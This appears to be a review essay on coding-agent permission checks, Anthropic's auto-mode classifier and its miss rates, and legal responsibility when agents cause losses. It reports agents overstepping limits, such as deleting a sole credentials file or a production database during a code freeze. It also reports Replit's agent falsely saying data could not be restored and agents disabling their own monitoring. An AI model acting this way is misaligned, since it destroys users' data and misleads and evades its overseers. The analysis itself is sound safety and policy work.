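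*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the harness matters. The study covered four products and 500 harmless tasks, with about 7,500 runs in total. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted that file.

OpenHands, which stops and asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which ran with more permissive settings, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness. These products also differ in ways other than their defaults, but a harness that makes the agent stop looks more effective than a tool the agent can ignore.

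### Asking too little and asking too much

Frequent stops also cause problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of failure in 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents. Using a language model, they identified 6,623 reports of an agent handling delegated work in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 types.

In 276 reports (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, which Mittal and colleagues call under-escalation. In 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have gone ahead, which they call over-escalation. Another 498 (7.5%) described an agent doing work outside the task.

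People tend to post about failures that upset them, so these counts don't show that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much. Mittal and colleagues also showed examples of the failures to 73 experienced users, and how often these users had encountered each type was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

The users' ratings are more informative, although only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Over-escalation was among the mildest failures, with an average severity of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Users considered under-escalation both serious and hard to notice. These users would apparently prefer an unnecessary question to an unwanted action.

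That preference holds only while users read the questions. Claude Code's users now reject 3% of permission prompts, down from 7% in March 2026, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

### How auto mode judges consent

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

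The classifier bases its decisions on the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, mainly because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions.

For each action that needs review, the classifier assesses the action's actual effect. It checks whether the action falls into a prohibited category, such as destroying data, sending private information outside or changing things shared with other people. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user's words authorise the action itself, not just the goal behind it. A quick first pass clears most actions, and a slower pass with written reasoning reviews the rest.

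In the branches case, the classifier receives the request "clean up old branches" and a command that would delete branches on the server. It should block the command, because the request is vague and the damage would be permanent. The agent can then look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The job case is harder to judge on this evidence. The user never named a job, so the classifier has grounds to block the agent's choice. But if the agent looked up who owned each job and chose correctly, the classifier can't confirm it, because the owner's name appears only in tool output. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against hostile text.

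### What Anthropic's tests measured

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's saved history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

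The quick pass alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower pass, which adds reasoning, removed nearly all of these false alarms, but it also made the classifier more likely to infer consent that the user had not given.

Agents can misread what a user has consented to. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

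In August, Anthropic published a comparison of the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

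A tired reviewer adds almost nothing to an automatic check, at least when the danger is obvious. Testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and approved 800 that it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The vendor ran the study in a test environment where testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own databases would probably catch more than 13.6%.

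Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The lower rate in auto mode is consistent with the earlier evidence, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

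These comparisons are with typical users. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action closely, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### When nobody has stated the limits

The commands in the August study were plainly dangerous, so a reviewer could reject them without knowing much about what the user wanted. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested cases where authorisation depended on limits the user had in mind. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, with an answer key that listed what the agent was allowed to change.

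The products' automatic checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond those limits. They blocked authorised actions at rates not significantly different from those for out-of-scope actions, so there was little sign that they could distinguish the two. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own.

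Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the permitted scope. In the experiment files task, for example, the sentence limited the agent to deleting files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and a particular part of the software. They submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again, with and without the added sentence.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
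|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checkers' decisions vary from run to run, so Claude Code's miss rate was 54% the first time and is 67% in the table. Even so, stating the scope reduced both kinds of error in all three products. Stronger models did not reliably help, because they had no better way to infer an unstated rule. Some of the remaining errors came from treating harmlessness as consent. Codex's checker approved several actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because it predicted little damage.

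Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 complete reruns, none proposed an out-of-scope action. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with changes the user hadn't authorised. The agents also finished more of the work correctly, and Claude Code's share of tasks with the right final result rose from 25% to 94%.

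Qu and colleagues found the same effect by removing the statement of what the user had consented to. Claude Code's rate of overstepping then rose from 0% to 17.1%. Agents seem to respect written limits much more reliably than ones they have to infer.

The scope sentences in the experiment by Yang and colleagues came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will leave things out, and nobody has tested how well incomplete scope sentences work. A user who wants to clean up old branches can easily write "only on my computer", but may not know that a colleague still uses one of the branches.

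The agent can often find out that a request has several possible targets and ask which one the user meant. Ji and colleagues observed that agents asked more often as the target became less certain, probably because they could list the candidates for the user to choose from. Users can also answer this question more easily than most, since they generally recognise their own job when they see it.

Agency law offers a useful standard for what an agent should disclose when it asks for consent. The American Law Institute requires an agent seeking consent to an act that would otherwise breach its duty of loyalty to disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act within the ordinary course of the work. By that standard, an agent that shows the user only a delete command hasn't given them what they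 need to decide. A better prompt would list the 14 branches the agent plans to delete, identify the three that belong to colleagues, and warn that none of the 14 can be restored.

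## Who answers for the result when the agent helped write the specification?

Suppose a developer at a small company asks a coding agent to move the customer records to a new database. The agent drafts a three-page specification in which it plans to copy the tables, split each address into separate fields, check that the number of records matches, and delete the old tables. The draft doesn't mention a backup, and the developer approves it without reading it. The agent's code can't split some of the addresses and leaves those fields blank. The number of records still matches, so the agent deletes the old tables, which held the company's only copy of those addresses.

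The addresses would have survived if the agent had included a backup, the developer had noticed that it was missing, the company had kept nightly copies, or the agent's login had not allowed it to delete tables. Each failure was necessary for the loss, so asking who caused the loss doesn't settle who should answer for it.

Different parties can cause a harm, be answerable for it and be legally liable for it. A party causes harm if it contributes to that harm. It is answerable if others can fairly ask it for an explanation, and blame it if the explanation is poor. It is legally liable if a court can order it to pay or hold it to a contract, sometimes even when it wasn't at fault. The agent helped cause the loss but can't compensate anyone, while the company might have to compensate its customers even if its managers acted sensibly.

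### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that when machines learn, there can be nobody to hold responsible for what they do. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator answers for what it does. But if a machine learns, its maker and operator can't, even in principle, predict its behaviour, and Matthias concludes that they can't rightly be held responsible or liable for it. Society must then either accept the gap in responsibility or give up such machines, and Matthias considers giving them up unrealistic.

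The argument depends on how much a person must be able to predict. Anyone who uses coding agents can know that they sometimes leave out important steps, and that deleting the only copy of something is permanent. The developer could not have known that the agent would omit a backup from this draft, but that general knowledge is enough to make some precautions reasonable, just as a dog's owner has reason to use a leash without knowing whom the dog might bite.

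Another reply is that people who use a machine for their own purposes accept responsibility when they start it, and they remain responsible even when it then acts freely. This argument works better for deciding who must repair the damage than for deciding who deserves blame. A user who took every sensible precaution may still owe customers an explanation and an effort to recover their data. Philosophers who separate culpability from other kinds of responsibility can therefore accept that nobody is to blame for some losses and still hold that someone must answer for them.

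Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite failure, in which too much responsibility falls on one person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists people in that position, including the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots in an Air France crash and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

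The law can hold people responsible for something software mostly controls, as it does with airline pilots. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots responsible for its operation throughout, and courts have consistently upheld this.

The rule is defensible for pilots, who have long training, can take over from the autopilot, and can refuse to fly. A clear duty also discourages everyone in the cockpit from assuming that someone else is watching. The rule is harder to defend for a developer who has two minutes to approve a long document on a subject they barely know. Elish's concept helps identify cases where blame exceeds control, but it doesn't establish how much blame the operator should have received.

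Both problems could arise in the migration case. The agent's vendor could argue that nobody can predict what a language model will leave out, and the company could point to the developer's approval. If both arguments succeeded, the developer would take all the blame despite having the least influence over the agent's design and permissions.

### What the approver could know and control

Under a simple rule, whoever approves a specification would answer for everything in it. This would ensure that someone is always responsible, but whether that is the right person depends on what they could have known and done.

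Let q be the probability that the developer would have noticed the missing backup by reading the agent's faulty draft carefully. Such a reading would have lowered the chance of losing the data by q, which might be 0.9 for an experienced database engineer and 0.1 for a marketing manager who has never moved a database. Not reading the draft greatly raised the engineer's chance of losing the data but raised the manager's only slightly, so it is unfair to blame them equally for the loss.

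The marketing manager was still wrong to approve the document without reading it. Colleagues take an approval to mean that somebody has checked the document, and they may skip their own checks as a result. That assurance was false, whether or not reading the document would have helped. The manager could also have refused to approve it or asked an engineer to look at it.

That last point is the best argument for the simple rule, but it assumes that refusing is a real option. If the employer expects a decision within the hour and has no engineer available, it has chosen an approver with a one-in-ten chance of catching the mistake, and it should answer for relying on that approval. Employers have good reason to expect missed mistakes, given the evidence on how often tired reviewers approve dangerous commands.

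Responsibility depends on control as well as knowledge. The developer could have stopped the migration before it began but may have had no power over the agent's permissions or the company's backups. Afterwards, the developer could explain what happened but not restore the data. Feeling responsible is a poor guide to who had control, since some of the students who felt responsible for defects could not have changed the code without the agent.

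An approver should answer for the decisions visible in the draft, for mistakes they had the skill and time to catch, and for approving anything they knew they had not checked. The remaining responsibility belongs to whoever could have prevented the loss, usually the employer or the vendor.

### The user, the employer and the vendor

How much responsibility each party should bear depends on who wrote the specification. The table applies the test of knowledge and control to the lost addresses to show who should answer for them. It does not cover legal liability.

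| | The user wrote the specification | The agent inferred it | They wrote it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Omitting the backup, if they had the skill to know it was needed | Delegating a permanent deletion without setting limits | Choices they made, omissions they could have caught, and approving the text unread |
| Employer | Permissions, backups and the choice of author | Permissions, backups and allowing work with no approved text | Permissions, backups and the time and skill available for review |
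| Vendor | Deleting the only copy without a warning | Omitting a standard precaution, and deleting without a warning | Omitting the precaution from the draft, and failing to draw attention to the deletion |

The vendor's defence is strongest when the user wrote the specification, because the agent did what it was told. But that defence is incomplete, because a competent human engineer given the same instructions would probably have asked where the backup was before deleting anything, and vendors sell agents on the promise that they can do an engineer's work.

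The vendor has the weakest defense when the agent inferred the specification. The user had no written specification in which to notice that the backup was missing, and backing up data before permanently deleting it is a standard precaution that the agent could have inferred without knowing anything private about the user. The vendor is less to blame when the loss came from an unusual preference. An agent that keeps one copy of each repeated number has made a reasonable guess, so a user who wanted every copy removed can't put much blame on the vendor.

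Responsibility is hardest to judge when the agent and the user write the specification together, because a single approval covers what both contributed. If the agent had asked, "Should I delete the old tables without a backup?" and the developer had said yes, the developer would be far more responsible than for approving a draft that didn't mention backups. A record of the conversation is therefore more useful than the finished specification for deciding who is responsible.

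The employer's responsibility changes least, because the employer controls the agent's access and the company's backups no matter who writes the specification. A nightly backup would have protected against mistakes by any developer or agent.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

American law had a rule for software that acts without human review long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to records without review by an individual. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

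The Act covers transactions, so it wouldn't determine who pays for the lost addresses. The Act would matter if the agent had rented extra storage during the migration. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The company would therefore have trouble escaping the storage contract by arguing that the agent had written the specification and nobody had read it.

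According to the comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. This is stricter than the law for human agents, whose principals can sometimes avoid a contract because the agent exceeded the authority they were given. But the drafters foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts free to consider those abilities. The Act also leaves attribution and the terms of a contract largely to other law, so a user could still dispute what they had authorised.

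Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes. For example, an individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a seller's automated system can cancel if the system offers no chance to correct the error. To cancel, they must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

That right covers an error an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It doesn't cover an order for 1,000 that the buyer's own agent placed because it misread a specification. The comments call this a system error and leave it mainly to the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* expects these old statutes to govern mistaken purchases by today's shopping agents, so buyers may have less protection from an agent's mistakes than from their own.

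### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes one defence that could create a responsibility gap in court. AB 316, the bill that created the section, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

If a customer sued in California over the lost addresses, neither the vendor nor the company could use the defence that the agent had acted on its own. But the section doesn't make either of them liable, and it expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The vendor could show that the developer approved the specification without reading it, and the developer's side could show that the vendor's agent wrote it. Authorship therefore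 matters as evidence, although the section doesn't mention it.

The California Assembly's final analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), calls it "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the autonomy defence. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would stop companies from raising foreseeability and user error, and so risk making them strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. The enacted text addresses most of that objection because it still lets defendants make those arguments.

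It also leaves part of Matthias's gap open. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in an earlier analysis that courts may struggle when neither developers nor users could foresee how an AI system would behave. A customer who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. The customer has a good case if the vendor skipped obvious tests, but a weak one if everyone took reasonable care and the agent failed in a way nobody expected.

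### The EU's rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. It counts software as a product, but it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it does not yet apply on 5 December.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, which is a much narrower excuse than the unpredictability Matthias describes. Agents are widely known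 to omit steps, so a vendor would struggle to use this defence in the migration case.

The company could not claim for its lost records, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If the migration had destroyed customers' family photographs, those customers might have a claim. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would therefore be liable for certain physical harm, but not simply for money the agent wasted. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the position of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes.

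The effect of approving a draft specification without reading it depends on who approves it. If someone uses an agent to move their own photographs, approves an unread draft that includes no backup, and loses them, a court may reduce the vendor's liability because the injured person was at fault. If a developer at a photo storage company approves such a draft and a customer loses photographs, the developer is a third party, so the vendor of a defective agent can't use the developer's carelessness to reduce what it owes the customer.

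The directive makes authorship matter directly in one situation. The maker of a defective component can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the instructions of the company that made the finished product. Suppose a photo company orders a storage module and its written specification says not to keep backups. The module's maker could use that document in its defense. Its defense would be weaker if its own agent had drafted the specification and the photo company had only accepted it. The directive doesn't specify whether accepting a draft counts as giving instructions, so companies that write specifications together should record who proposed what.

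The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for such a law. But members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

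The EU's AI Act regulates conduct before anything goes wrong and doesn't give injured people compensation. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for human overseers to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

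These duties resemble the test of knowledge and control. An employer that told an untrained marketing manager to approve drafts within the hour would not meet them. But the duties apply only to certain uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They probably would not cover a coding agent moving a small shop's customer records.

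The oversight duties are also not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices was also postponed, to August 2028, and that the duties themselves have not changed. Other parts of the Act already apply.

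| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who has to answer | Does it matter who wrote the instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | In force in every US state except New York | Generally the person or company using the agent | No, for whether a contract can exist |
| California's section 1714.46 | In force | Whoever is liable under existing law, without the autonomy defence | Only as evidence of fault or causation |
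| EU product liability directive | Applies to products marketed after 8 December | The manufacturer, and sometimes others in the supply chain | Yes, when a component's maker followed the product maker's instructions |
| AI Act's human oversight duties | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and organisations using high-risk systems | No |

### Vendors' terms and the Linux kernel's rule

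Contracts often move responsibility back to the user. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also generally limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Under terms like these, the company that lost its addresses might recover no more than its subscription fees, whoever wrote the specification.

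Such terms bind the customer who accepted them, but they don't show that the customer could have caught the mistake. They also can't override the EU directive, which prevents manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. A $100 cap would therefore not defeat a valid claim over destroyed family photographs.

The Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants also makes the person who submits AI-generated code fully responsible for it. That person must review all of the code, check its licensing and add their own "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI agents may not add that line, but an "Assisted-by" line can record which tool helped.

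This rule applies regardless of who wrote the specification. It is fairer than blaming whoever clicked "approve", because submitters must review the code before they accept responsibility, and nobody has to submit a patch they don't understand. Other developers also review the patch before it enters the kernel. A company that copied only the sentence about full responsibility, without giving submitters the time to review or the freedom to refuse, would create a moral crumple zone.

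The sign-off covers only the origin and licence of the code, so a contributor can honestly sign code that later turns out to contain a bug.

### Replit and Amazon

Two companies responded differently when a coding agent damaged a live system. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no changes during a code freeze. The agent deleted the production database anyway. It told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, although a rollback later worked.

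Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. In effect, the vendor accepted responsibility for a missing safeguard. A better specification would not have solved the problem, because Lemkin had already stated the relevant limit and the agent needed a barrier it could not ignore.

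In the second case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon Web Services service had gone down the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's Kiro make changes and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said that the interruption affected a single service in one region in mainland China, and that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

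Amazon may well be right about the permissions, since an agent without the power to delete the environment could not have deleted it. But too much access and a bad decision by the agent can both be causes, just as the missing backup and the agent's power to delete tables were in the migration case. Amazon also sold the tool and employed the person it called the user. It responded by changing the company's procedures, which suggests that the fault went beyond one engineer's carelessness.

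Neither company's account depended on who had written the specification. Replit accepted the blame and Amazon blamed a user, but both changed what an agent could access or who had to check its work. Both were also protecting a product, so their statements are better evidence of how companies assign responsibility than of how it should be assigned.

### What a signed mandate can prove

Payment companies have a reason to record what users approved, because the merchant, the bank and the customer may disagree about who should pay if an agent buys the wrong thing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records.

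The original version has two main ways for a user to approve a purchase. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If the agent will buy something later without them, they sign an intent mandate that sets conditions the purchase must meet, such as a price limit and an expiry date.

Suppose a user signs an intent mandate for two concert tickets at no more than $200 in total. If the agent pays $250, the mandate settles the dispute by showing that the agent exceeded its limit. If the agent pays $180 for two seats behind a pillar, it has complied, although the user would never have chosen those seats. In that case, the mandate shows only that the choice of seats was left open.

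In that version of AP2, the shopping agent writes the plain-language description of what the user wants, and the user confirms it. This divides the work as in the migration case and has the same weakness. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the user's key approved this exact text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the user read the text, understood it or noticed what was missing.

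The law often doesn't require that proof either. According to the comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, clicking "I agree" should bind a person who first had the chance to see the website's conditions. The Act's definition of an electronic signature requires an intention to sign, which a person can have without understanding every term. A signature may therefore be enough to make a user liable even when it is weak evidence that they deserve blame.

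A signed specification could even make blame less fair. If the company's records contained only the developer's signature on the migration document, the developer would be the easiest to blame, because the records would not show the agent's omission or the employer's choice of permissions. A fairer record would also include who drafted each requirement, which warnings the agent gave, and who set its permissions.

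Having the user sign specific decisions, rather than only the whole document, would help most. A developer who signs "Delete the old tables; no backup exists" has at least been shown the important fact. They might still click without thinking, and someone without technical knowledge might not realise how serious the risk is. But if the data is lost, that signature is much better evidence of a choice than one at the end of three pages that never mentioned a backup.
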